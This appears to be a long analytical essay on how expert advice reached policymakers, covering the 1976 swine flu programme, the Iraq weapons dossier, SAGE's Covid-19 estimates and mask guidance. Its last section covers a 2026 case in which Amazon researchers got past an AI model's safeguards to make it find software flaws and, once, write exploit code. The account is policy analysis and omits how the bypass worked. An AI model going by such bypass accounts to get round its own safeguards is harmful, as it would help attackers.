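Mathews had conflated the chance that the virus would spread with the chance that it would be as deadly as in 1918. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that a 2% chance of a 2% chance is very small. It is 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500. Even if both chances were 20%, the combined probability would be only 4%.

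Ford asked to hear from scientists directly. On 24 March he met a group that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who developed the two polio vaccines. When he asked for a show of hands on whether to go ahead, every hand went up. He asked for objections and got a long silence, then offered to speak privately with anyone who had doubts. One expert later regretted not saying that the government should wait until it was sure the threat was real. Most of those Neustadt and Fineberg interviewed had assumed that Ford had already decided and that the meeting was for show. Ford took the vote as unanimous support and announced the programme the same afternoon.

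Nobody had invited Russell Alexander, the adviser who had argued most for a pause. At the meeting on 10 March he had asked at what point they would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead, but he never got an answer. Sencer's memo then presented the whole programme as "go or no go". Manufacturers needed an answer within two weeks to order the eggs in which they grew the vaccine, but the decision to inject people could have waited. Sencer's staff had a serious argument against waiting: vaccination takes two weeks to produce immunity, and air travel could spread flu across the country before then.

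Vaccinations began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people, but the pandemic never came. That autumn doctors found only one human case of swine flu that they could not trace directly to pigs. They also began to see vaccinated patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is occasionally fatal, and the government suspended the programme on 16 December. Early estimates put the risk at about 1 in 105,000 for the syndrome and 1 in 2 million for death. In February 1977 Califano announced that Sencer would leave the CDC. A television science reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that the CDC had "lost its innocence" after being almost the last federal agency that journalists widely respected.

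Neustadt and Fineberg concluded that specialists had been overconfident in theories based on very little evidence, and that Sencer had made his superiors decide more than they needed to. They thought the government should have made the vaccine immediately but started vaccinating people only after a second outbreak. They also wanted experts to give probabilities, because two people who give different numbers have to explain why. Sencer and Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, were proud that they had refused to give Ford a probability. For officials whose experts won't give numbers, Neustadt and Fineberg recommended asking, as Alexander had, what evidence would change the plan and what the new plan would be.

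A probability estimate might not have changed Mathews's mind. He told Neustadt and Fineberg that no politician could explain to voters after a pandemic that the government had done nothing because the chance was "just two or five percent". But an estimate could have helped Ford later. As long as Cooper told him only that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown, Ford had no way to notice that months without another outbreak had made a pandemic less likely.

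The absence of a pandemic doesn't show that the decision was wrong. Advisers who put the chance at 2–20% expected no pandemic at least four times in five. With Mathews's figure of a million deaths and the lowest combined probability, 0.04%, a vaccine that prevented all of those deaths would save 400 lives on average. Giving it to all 213 million Americans would cause about 107 deaths from Guillain-Barré syndrome, a risk that nobody had estimated in March. On these generous assumptions, vaccinating everyone could look better than doing nothing.

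Storing the vaccine was a stronger option than either. It would have kept much of the benefit if swine flu had returned, and nobody would have suffered side effects if it hadn't. How much benefit it kept would have depended on how quickly the states could act. Leading sceptics claimed the states could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a new outbreak, which might have been too slow for the places it reached first. Making the vaccine was therefore reasonable given what Ford's advisers knew in March, but the case for promising to inject everyone was much weaker.

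### The intelligence on Iraqi weapons

The swine flu advisers kept their doubts to themselves. British intelligence analysts wrote theirs down in 2002, but the public still didn't see them.

The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which produces the British government's main intelligence assessments, judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, had no agents with first-hand knowledge of the weapons programmes, so analysts had to infer most of what they reported. They also knew that Iraq had used chemical weapons before and was trying to deceive United Nations inspectors, which made it natural to suspect the worst. The JIC warned in its classified assessments that the intelligence was limited.

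In September 2002 the government published a dossier based on these assessments, without the warnings. It included a claim that Iraq could deploy some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order. The prime minister, Tony Blair, told the House of Commons that the intelligence was "extensive, detailed and authoritative". The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003 and found no stockpiles. According to The Independent, MI6 later withdrew some of its sources' reports as unreliable, including claims that Iraq had recently produced biological agents.

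The government appointed a committee under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, in February 2004. In *The Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Butler (2004) told journalists at the launch that the committee had about five months to report. The committee found that the dossier may have left readers with the impression of "fuller and firmer intelligence" than existed, and that Blair's description may have reinforced this (PBS, 2004). It called the omission of the JIC's warnings "a serious weakness" (RFE/RL, 2004). It also found that the 45-minute claim should not have appeared without an explanation of which weapons it was thought to refer to.

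Butler did not find that politicians had deliberately distorted the intelligence. The committee concluded that the dossier went to the "outer limits" of the evidence but not beyond them, and that the blame was collective, according to a summary by the Acronym Institute. Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004) explains that the evidence was part of the problem, because MI6 had not checked its human sources properly and the government relied on them too much.

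The committee also criticised how analysts and politicians had worked together. John Scarlett, the JIC's chairman, had asked for and been given responsibility for the dossier. According to The Independent, Butler concluded that publishing it in the JIC's name led people to place more weight on the intelligence "than it could bear", and that the work strained Scarlett's ability to remain neutral. Lord Hutton, a judge who led an earlier inquiry, thought Scarlett might have been "subconsciously influenced" by suggestions on wording from Blair's press staff, the historian Peter Hennessy writes in a British Academy article. Analysts who help a government present its case in public find it harder to tell that government the case is weak.

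A US presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. It found no sign that political pressure had changed those judgements, but it criticised the daily briefings for senior officials, which repeated the same claims under dramatic headlines, making a few sources seem like many. Ministers and presidents rely on intelligence they did not collect, which puts them in the certainty trough, where people see less uncertainty than those who produced the evidence. Repetition of this kind makes them more certain still.

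Given Iraq's history, it was reasonable in 2002 to suspect that it still had some of these weapons, but the government presented the suspicion too firmly, and JIC members knew enough to see that. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no stockpiles over the next few months. Butler's committee was surprised that neither the analysts nor the ministers formally re-examined the intelligence in response.

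One reform after Butler's report dealt directly with the lost caveats by adding a box on the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence to the front page of every JIC assessment, beside the main judgements. Scarlett described the change to the later Iraq Inquiry, which reports it in *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*. A minister who reads only that page now sees the doubts as well. The public is less protected, because a published version can still omit the box.

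### Evidence, wording and the adviser's role

All four cases involved weak or incomplete evidence, but better evidence would not have helped equally in each.

| Case | Evidence | Wording | Adviser and politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSE | Thin, with an untested comparison to sheep | **Main failure:** ministers and officials dropped the warning | Ministers used scientists' authority to calm the public |
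| L'Aquila | Nobody could predict the earthquake, and the scientists knew it | "Unlikely" became "no danger" | **Main failure:** an official announced the conclusion before the experts met |
| Swine flu | Thin, with too much faith in theories about pandemics | Advisers gave no numbers, and "possible" became "will" | **Main failure:** Sencer pressed his superiors into a single decision |
| Iraqi weapons | **Main failure:** the central judgement was wrong and the sources poorly checked | The dossier omitted the JIC's warnings | The JIC's chairman took charge of a document that made the government's case |

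Better wording would have made the most difference in the BSE case, where Southwood's group had already written the sentence the public needed and ministers only had to keep repeating it. Restoring every caveat to the Iraq dossier would have made readers less sure of its central judgement and might have led Parliament to ask harder questions, but the judgement would still have been false. Only better sources or a proper review of the inspectors' findings could have corrected it.

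At L'Aquila and in the swine flu programme, the advice went wrong because somebody wanted a particular result. At L'Aquila it was De Bernardinis, a government official, who used the authority of science for a reassurance that the scientists had not given. In the swine flu programme it was Sencer, a public health expert. Neustadt and Fineberg think he saw it as his job to make elected politicians do the right thing. Rules that protect experts from political pressure might have helped at L'Aquila, but they would not have restrained Sencer. Ford needed to hear from experts who disagreed with Sencer, and a show of hands in front of the president was a poor way to do that.

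We can't estimate from these cases how often confident advice fails, because governments set up inquiries after disasters and embarrassments, and nobody investigates a reassurance that turned out to be right. The investigators also knew how each story ended, which makes missed warnings look more obvious than they were at the time, so their most reliable findings are those that don't depend on the outcome. For example, Southwood's warning was in print in 1989, and Alexander asked his question in March 1976, when nobody could know whether the pandemic would come.

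## Scientific advice in the first months of Covid-19

By 2020 the British government had a set procedure for getting scientific advice in an emergency, but its advisers still underestimated how fast Covid-19 was spreading. They also gave ministers too narrow a range of estimates.

### How SAGE worked

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) meets only during an emergency. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, called its first meeting on Covid-19 for 22 January 2020 and chaired it with Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer. More than 350 scientists contributed over the next two years, most of them unpaid. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), by the former judge who chaired the public inquiry into the pandemic, describes how their advice reached ministers.

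In the early months, most questions came from the officials who support COBR, the government's emergency committee. Questions about how the virus would spread went to SPI-M-O, a group of modellers from several universities. Each team ran its own model, then the group compared the results and agreed on a consensus statement, which civil servants largely wrote. Members challenged one another's assumptions with "tell me why I'm wrong" so often that they shortened it to TMWIW, according to the group's co-chair, Medley, in *A consensus of evidence*. SAGE then combined the modelling with advice from other fields. Its official advice was the minutes of its meetings, which Vallance and Whitty approved. They also briefed the prime minister, Boris Johnson, in person.

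Britain adopted the single agreed statement after a review of its response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Medley estimated that reaching consensus delayed advice by two days at most. But the minutes left out minority opinions and only occasionally gave a level of confidence. Whitty told the Inquiry that SAGE should have given confidence levels from the start. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist in the modelling group, thought that a single view gave policymakers too few options. Whitty replied that he and Vallance had described the range of opinion when they briefed Johnson, though this helped only the people at those briefings.

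Jonathan Van-Tam, one of Whitty's deputies, defended the consensus method, arguing that a prime minister who heard several opinions would ask the chief advisers which one to believe and end up acting on one person's view. Hallett agreed that the method had worked on balance, and thought that recording every variant of opinion would have taken too long. But she asked for future minutes to state the group's confidence and explain the main uncertainties. This would add only a few sentences, and even one could have changed how ministers understood the situation in March 2020.

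### How fast infections were doubling

On 2 March the modellers thought it "highly likely" that the virus was already spreading within Britain, according to SPI-M-O's *Consensus Statement on 2019 Novel Coronavirus (Covid-19)* (2020). They had little British data. The statement gave a doubling time, the time it takes for the number of infections to double, of four to six days. POST, Parliament's science research office, notes that this figure came from Wuhan.

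John Edmunds, a modeller at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, sat on SAGE and three other advisory groups. On Channel 4 News on 13 March, he accepted that confirmed cases were doubling every 2.5 days, but said this was because of more contact tracing and that the true figure was about five days. Pearce (2020) compares his remarks with SAGE's minutes in *Trouble in the trough*. A week later, SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020) used data on intensive care patients and gave a shorter doubling time. Minutes published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) show that Whitty still gave COBR a figure of four to five days that same day.

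| Date | Who gave the estimate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | SPI-M-O | 4–6 days |
| 13 March | Edmunds, on television | About 5 days |
| 16 March | SAGE, in its minutes | 5–6 days |
| 16 March | Vallance, in public | "Every five days or so" |
| 20 March | SPI-M-O, for intensive care cases | 3–5 days |
| 20 March | Whitty, at COBR | 4–5 days |
| 23 March | SAGE, in its minutes | 3–4 days |

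Over 14 days, a thousand infections grow to about 7,000 if they double every five days (2^(14/5) ≈ 7), but to about 25,000 if they double every three days (2^(14/3) ≈ 25).

The shorter doubling time also leaves less time to act. The modellers estimated that any new measure would take two to three weeks to reduce intensive care admissions. Suppose measures take 21 days to work, and Covid patients need one thirty-second of the available intensive care beds today, so five doublings will fill them. If demand doubles every five days, the beds fill in 25 days and ministers have four days to decide. If it doubles every three days, the beds fill in 15 days, so measures needed to start six days ago.

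Britain had reported only 590 cases and ten deaths by 12 March 2020, and Whitty told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that people could not conceive how quickly such numbers would become very large. Vallance wrote in his diary in July 2020 that Johnson "just couldn't get" doubling times. An adviser can replace the doubling time with the number of patients hospitals should expect in two weeks, at the fastest and slowest plausible growth rates.

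### Why the estimate was too slow and too certain

A doubling time depends partly on R0, the number of people each infected person infects when nobody is immune. Modellers at Imperial College London assumed values from 2.0 to 2.6, with 2.4 as their central figure. Edmunds's team estimated 2.7 but thought it could credibly be as high as 3.9. As a rough guide, if everyone who catches the virus passes it on 6.5 days later, an R0 of 2.4 gives a doubling time of about 5.1 days and an R0 of 3.9 gives about 3.3 days. Ministers heard "5–6 days", which excluded the shorter doubling times implied by the higher R0 estimates.

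Pearce explains this with MacKenzie's certainty trough, since Edmunds both produced results and used them. Edmunds described the uncertainty in detail in his scientific paper but defended a single number as an adviser. Pearce also found that 17 experts sat on at least three of the advisory groups, which left fewer outsiders to question the models. But Pearce took the high R0 values from a version of the work published later, so SAGE may not have seen the same range in March.

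Edmunds also had a reasonable argument, because confirmed cases rise faster than infections when a country increases testing. Someone could have checked it, though. If infections double every five days and confirmed cases every 2.5, the share of infections that testing finds must also double every five days. On 20 March the modellers used intensive care figures. These depend less on testing, because people who can't breathe go to hospital anyway, but they reflect infections from weeks earlier.

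There was an earlier warning in *UK predictions for SAGE*, a paper for the advisers, which estimated a doubling time of less than three days. It pointed out that Italy, with all its restrictions in place, had slowed growth only to a doubling every 5.5 to 6 days. Imperial had assumed about the same rate for Britain with no restrictions.

### When the advice and the policy changed

The advisers had misjudged both how many people already had the virus and how fast it was spreading. They noticed the first mistake sooner. By 13 March it was clear that there were several times more cases than they had thought, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*. That day SAGE advised that there were no scientific grounds for delaying social distancing, according to the minutes cited in *SAGE advice and political decision-making* (Evans, 2021).

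On 16 March the government asked people to keep their distance from one another, and whole households to isolate if a member had symptoms. The same day Imperial published Report 9, which showed that the health service would be overwhelmed unless the government tried to suppress the epidemic instead of slowing it. SAGE recorded a shorter doubling time on 23 March, and Johnson announced a mandatory lockdown that evening.

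The date of the correction is disputed. In evidence to the Inquiry, Vallance put it at around 14 to 16 March, which would help to explain the change of policy on the 16th. A letter to the Inquiry from the blog julesandjames (2023) argued that the documents did not support this, since SAGE's minutes still gave 5–6 days on the 16th. Whitty's figure at COBR on the 20th also suggests that the new estimate had not yet reached ministers. Some advisers may have changed their minds before the minutes were updated, but a minister relying on the official advice would have spent the week before lockdown with a figure that understated how fast the epidemic was growing.

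Evans disagrees with Pearce about who was at fault. He read the minutes of all 18 SAGE meetings from 22 January to 23 March and found that they set out many of the limits of what scientists knew. He therefore considers the failure mainly political, and thinks ministers and scientists alike wanted more certainty than the data could provide in time. The advisers could say with confidence how many people had tested positive, but ministers needed a forecast of how the virus would spread through the country, a much bolder claim that would normally take far longer to establish.

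Pearce has the stronger case on the doubling time, because a minister could not learn from a general warning about poor data that infections might be growing 25-fold in two weeks instead of sevenfold. Evans is more persuasive about the delay as a whole, because ministers knew by 13 March that the epidemic was well ahead of where they had thought, and they could see that waiting was dangerous without knowing the exact doubling time.

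The advisers also overestimated what milder measures could achieve. Until mid-March, the plan was to apply restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave of infections over the summer. According to the BBC, Vallance later said the scientists had been "wrong" to think they could do this.

### The Inquiry's verdict and the 23,000 deaths

In findings published in November 2025, the Inquiry judged the response of the UK's four governments "too little, too late". It found that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary, but that by 23 March ministers had no acceptable alternative. It praised SAGE for high-quality advice at extreme pace, though part of the report is headed "Flawed scientific advice", according to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*.

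The finding that drew most attention was that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by 48%, or about 23,000. The percentage came from modelling by Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial, and the Inquiry calculated the 23,000 figure itself. In the main report, Hallett wrote that modellers "estimated" that an earlier lockdown "could have" had this effect. In the executive summary, the wording became "modelling has established" that it "would have".

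The Office for Statistics Regulation questioned the wording in February 2026 in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*. The Inquiry's summary had lost a caveat. Replying for the Inquiry, Connah (2026) accepted that "established" was "too definitive" and explained that the error came from condensing an 800-page report.

Other critics rejected the estimate itself. Two academics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, argued that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as settled fact (Johnston, 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*). UnHerd (2025) cited a review of many studies, which found that lockdowns had reduced Covid deaths by just over 3% on average, and another study that found no benefit from locking down earlier.

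If a lockdown has the same effect whenever it starts, starting it one doubling of infections earlier roughly halves the deaths in that wave. The estimated 48% reduction therefore assumes that infections doubled about once in the week before 23 March. That is slower than SAGE's doubling time of three to four days, but it is consistent with people having already changed their behaviour. The estimate is plausible if the lockdown caused most of the later fall in infections, and too high if people would have stayed at home anyway. An average across many countries with different epidemics and rules can't show which was true in England, but it is a good reason to doubt that 23,000 is precise.

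Medley accepts that imposing the same restrictions earlier would have prevented deaths in the first wave. He objects for a different reason: a smaller first wave leaves more people without immunity, which makes later waves more likely and larger, and a count of deaths that stops on 1 July leaves out those waves. He also argues that science cannot determine whether the lockdown came "too late", because the answer depends on how people weigh health against jobs and freedom. Ministers or an inquiry can make that judgement, but they cannot derive it from a model.

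### Questions without a goal

The modellers could have been more useful if ministers had told them what they wanted to achieve. Edmunds told the Inquiry that his group was slow to model a lockdown in early March because it wasn't clear that such radical measures were politically acceptable. This is partly why ministers lacked detailed analysis of the lockdown they adopted three weeks later.

Many of the questions that did arrive were hard to answer. Vallance said some were too detailed for the evidence available, while the chairs of other groups described questions that were too broad or vague. Scientists had to work out what officials wanted before they could start. Departments also bypassed SAGE and sent requests straight to its sub-groups, sometimes with what one chair called "almost impossible timescales". Scientists seldom learned what became of their answers, and James Rubin, who chaired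 the group on behaviour, said its advice often seemed to vanish into "a black hole".

From the summer of 2020, officials sorted and tracked the requests. Whitty thought a central team of senior scientists and policymakers should have done this from the beginning. In a submission published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the Government Office for Science, which supports SAGE, said that nobody had offered a convincing alternative to SAGE and that many critics misunderstood its role. This is a fair defence of SAGE's part in how advice was commissioned, since a committee of scientists can't set the government's aims. It doesn't justify the narrow range for the doubling time, which the scientists chose themselves.

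### "Following the science"

In public, ministers often implied that scientists had made the decisions. They used some version of "following the science" at 15 of the 30 government press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Robin Swann, Northern Ireland's health minister, defended the phrase, saying that politicians considered the advice and then made the decisions. Whitty called it potentially misleading, because ministers rightly weighed economic and social questions too. Vallance thought it had made it harder to tell advice from policy.

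The slogan also suggested one settled scientific view, so every change in policy looked as though the science had been wrong. Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's first minister, described the situation better on 23 April, when she told the public that the science would "never be exact" and that her government would have to make careful judgements.

People could not check what science the ministers were following. SAGE published its first papers on 20 March, its members' names on 4 May and its minutes on 29 May. Officials had kept the names secret to protect members from lobbying, and by custom SAGE did not release minutes until an emergency was over. David King, a former chief scientific adviser, set up a rival group, Independent SAGE, to give advice publicly. Vallance, who had pressed for publication, told the Inquiry that the minutes and papers should have been public from the start.

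Openness exposed many of the scientists to threats and brought photographers to some of their homes. Two men assaulted Whitty in a London park in June 2021, and he needed police protection for nine months. Van-Tam's family received threats that their throats would be cut, and the police asked them to leave home for a few days. Devi Sridhar, who advised the Scottish government without pay, said she didn't know whether she would do it again.

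Whitty still thought publication should be the default, but warned that naming people might deter the best scientists from advising governments. Keeping names secret would not have protected Whitty or Van-Tam, since both appeared regularly at televised press conferences. Hallett thought the slogan might have contributed to the abuse, because it made scientists seem responsible for the restrictions. Its effect can't be measured well, but governments can easily stop using it. They can also publish advice without naming every contributor, and Hallett recommended helping advisers with security and counselling.

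### The reversal on face masks

Health officials' advice on masks mixed judgements about evidence with worries about supplies. On 29 February 2020 the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks. He wrote that they were "NOT effective" in protecting the general public, but that everyone would be at risk if health workers couldn't get them. In March Jenny Harries, England's deputy chief medical officer, told the BBC that masks were not a good idea for the average person and could trap the virus. The World Health Organization (WHO) wrote on 6 April that there was no evidence that masks protected healthy people in the community. It also warned that masks might give wearers a false sense of security and that hospitals could run short of them.

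Officials acknowledged the mask shortage, but often gave it less prominence than the claim that masks didn't help the public. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci pointed out in The New York Times on 17 March that people would wonder why masks worked for doctors and not for them. Part of the reason is that doctors have training, better masks and much closer contact with patients, but officials left this out of short messages. In June Anthony Fauci, the best-known American adviser on the pandemic, told the website TheStreet that concern about shortages had been a reason for the early advice. People who had taken that advice as a statement about whether masks worked had reason to feel misled.

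On 3 April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its advice and recommended cloth face coverings, citing evidence that people without symptoms could spread the virus. Masks were now meant to protect others from wearers who felt well but might be infected. Recommending cloth also left medical masks for hospitals. In late April SAGE reached a similar view on wearing cloth masks for short periods in crowded indoor spaces. England made masks compulsory on public transport on 15 June and in shops on 24 July.

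When the WHO changed its advice on masks on 5 June, it acknowledged that it still had no high-quality direct evidence that widespread mask-wearing worked. It had mainly lowered its standard of evidence, which made sense for a precaution as cheap as a cloth mask. The same reasoning had applied in March, though the case became stronger as scientists learned more about spread without symptoms.

The early advice against masks for the public had some basis. Few trials had tested masks outside hospitals, and panic buying could have caused shortages that killed health workers. Later results were modest. In a Danish trial published in November 2020, which measured only protection for the wearer, 1.8% of people advised to wear masks caught the virus, compared with 2.1% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance. In a much larger trial in Bangladesh, promoting masks to whole villages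 reduced confirmed symptomatic infections by about 9%.

The officials mistakenly treated "we have no evidence that masks work" as "masks don't work", so they couldn't change the advice without contradicting themselves. In March, they could have asked for the same behaviour in a way that let them change the advice later: "We don't yet know whether masks protect the public. Hospitals are short of medical masks, so please leave those for staff. We will review this advice as supplies improve and as we learn whether people without symptoms spread the virus."

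## AI findings acted on quickly, then reversed or revised

On a Thursday in June 2026, Amazon's chief executive told the White House about a finding concerning an AI model, and by Friday night nobody in the world could use the model. The US government reversed its decision 18 days later, but left unclear whether the finding had been wrong. The finding reached policymakers much faster than a better estimate of Covid-19's doubling time had in March 2020, when it took days to reach British ministers.

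### The order against Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of trusted organisations. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against hacking. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

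Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed.

| Date (US Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 June | Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentions the bypass on a White House call about something else, then tells the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent |
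| 12 June, about 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5.21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, barring foreign nationals from using the models |
| 12 June, by 10 p.m. | Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 14 June | Anthropic's technical staff are in Washington for talks |
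| 26 June | Lutnick lets more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 |

Lutnick's order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including those on Anthropic's own staff. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it had to block access for everyone.

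### Who had read the report

Few of the people who publicly argued about Amazon's report had read it. Jassy described the finding to Bessent by phone. Unnamed sources told Axios that Amazon had also called officials to share a written report (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). A White House official told Politico that the administration had checked the findings with the NSA and felt it had "proof" (*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, 2026). It isn't clear which officials read the report.

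Anthropic wrote on 12 June that Lutnick's letter contained no details of the danger and that the government had given the company only verbal evidence. But Anthropic had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order. It showed a copy to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report.

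Dozens of security professionals signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls. They argued that other models could reproduce the reported results, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Moussouris, who also signed, noted that her colleagues had not yet read the paper. The letter was therefore weak evidence about what Amazon had found, though it was good evidence of what security professionals use AI for.

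### What is established and what is not

Moussouris thought officials had misread the research. She told the Washington Examiner that Amazon's researchers had used only code with known flaws and code in which they had planted flaws (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026). They found no new vulnerabilities in real software. In her view, the requests that got past the safeguards were ones defenders need to make every day.

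The administration's account was much more alarming. Officials told Fox Business that Anthropic had not taken their concerns seriously. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* also reports that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Axios reported only that at least five other companies had called officials. Those companies may have found something themselves or been worried by what Amazon had found.

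The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to act. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote publicly that Amodei had refused to fix the problem. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused. Politico's sources said that Amodei asked for more time and information and did not commit to withdrawing the model. If so, both sides may be describing the same calls, since an official who wants a model offline within 90 minutes would take a request for more time as a refusal.

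| Claim | Basis | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon researchers got round some of Fable 5's safeguards | Anthropic, on the record, and Moussouris | Established |
| Weaker models could do the same things | Anthropic's own tests; Moussouris broadly agrees | Well supported, but mostly by the company with most to gain |
| The bypass opened the model's full hacking abilities | Administration officials, unnamed | No published evidence; Anthropic and Moussouris contradict it |
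| Other companies also raised the alarm | Unnamed sources | Nobody has named the companies or described their findings |
| Amodei refused to fix the problem | Sacks, on the record, and unnamed officials | Disputed |
| A China-linked group had gained access to Mythos | One unnamed source | Unsupported; Anthropic says the White House never raised it |

The claim about China also changed as it spread. Albergotti's article reported that the group was suspected of gaining access to Mythos. A day later, Nolan (2026) wrote in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the group was suspected of using the bypass Amazon discovered, which is a different and more specific allegation.

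Anthropic's first statement was also incomplete. On 12 June the company wrote that the technique had identified a few minor, previously known flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 June, added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Exploiting a flaw takes different skills from finding one, and officials had reason to care about exploitation. Anthropic then tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. That makes the omission less important, but people who relied on the first statement did not know there was an exploit to test other models on.

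### What a one-page note would have had to say

Officials apparently had good evidence that the bypass existed. To justify withdrawing the model, they also needed to know whether the bypass gave attackers anything they could not get elsewhere. If it did not, withdrawing the model would prevent almost none of the loss, so even a near-certain danger would not meet the threshold for action.

A useful note would therefore have put that comparison first. For example:

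> Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. We do not know whether this helps attackers more than models they can already use do. Anthropic says it does not. Government testers can check tonight by giving the same code to three other models.

Later in June, Anthropic proposed four criteria for scoring such bypasses, which would have covered most of the rest of the page. The first is the gain in capability over existing tools, discussed above. The second is breadth, meaning how many kinds of attack the technique helps with. Amazon's report described one technique, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak. The third is how much work an attacker would need to do. According to Moussouris, the researchers needed several manual steps. The fourth is how easily others could discover the technique, which nobody knew on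 12 June. The note would also have needed to include two facts: that all the flaws in the tests were already known or planted, and that the administration had no public evidence of anyone using the technique in an attack.

The officials' case for acting fast was better than most critics allowed. Anthropic had spent two months telling governments that models of this class were too dangerous to release without strong safeguards. Then a company with billions of dollars invested in Anthropic reported a way around them. If the bypass had defeated all the safeguards, waiting would have given attackers the whole weekend to use it. Asking Anthropic to pause Fable 5 for a day or two while testers ran the comparison would have been reasonable. Lutnick's order was much more damaging because it had no end date, specified no test for lifting it, and cut off defenders along with everyone else.

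Jassy's warning also seems to have lost a qualification before the order was issued. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy had stressed to Bessent his worry about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, but the order covered only Anthropic's. An administration official told Axios that other models did not reach the level Mythos had set. That may be true of their full abilities, but the bypass had not been shown to reach that level either.

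Even an excellent note might not have changed the decision. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had lost trust in Anthropic after it added about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111 with access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecoms company that they suspected of links to China. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, questioned whether hostility to Anthropic had played a part. Sacks denied that it had. If some officials already wanted the controls, Amazon's report gave them an opportunity to act, and doubts about the report mattered less.

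### Why the government lifted the controls

Lutnick announced on X that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In a letter quoted by The Indian Express (2026), he wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity.

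Three explanations fit these statements. Officials may have concluded that the bypass was minor all along. Anthropic may have fixed a real problem, since it trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Or the government may have got the cooperation it wanted. Anthropic reported that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and thought them extraordinarily strong. If the researchers thought this of the old safeguards, the first explanation is more likely, but this is Anthropic's summary of their view.

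The fix also partly settles a technical dispute. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic blocked the technique but admitted that the new filter interrupts harmless programming work more often.

Without a public explanation, the next official to receive such a report can't tell whether to act more slowly or do the same again. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI developers might now be less willing to discuss possible weaknesses with the government (Ma, 2026, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*). Evaluators depend on that willingness for most of their access.

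### How large a leap Mythos Preview was

The alarm in June rested on a claim Anthropic made on 7 April, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and described a leap in the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the company reported that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic restricted access to selected organisations, which would use the model to repair their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing.

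The response was quick. IAPS, another think tank, told policymakers in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* to treat Mythos as a national security risk "requiring urgent action". Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* reports that German banks consulted the authorities. Sceptics objected that outsiders could not check Anthropic's claims. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes one who thought the announcement "smells overhyped", partly because it was unclear how much people had helped the model.

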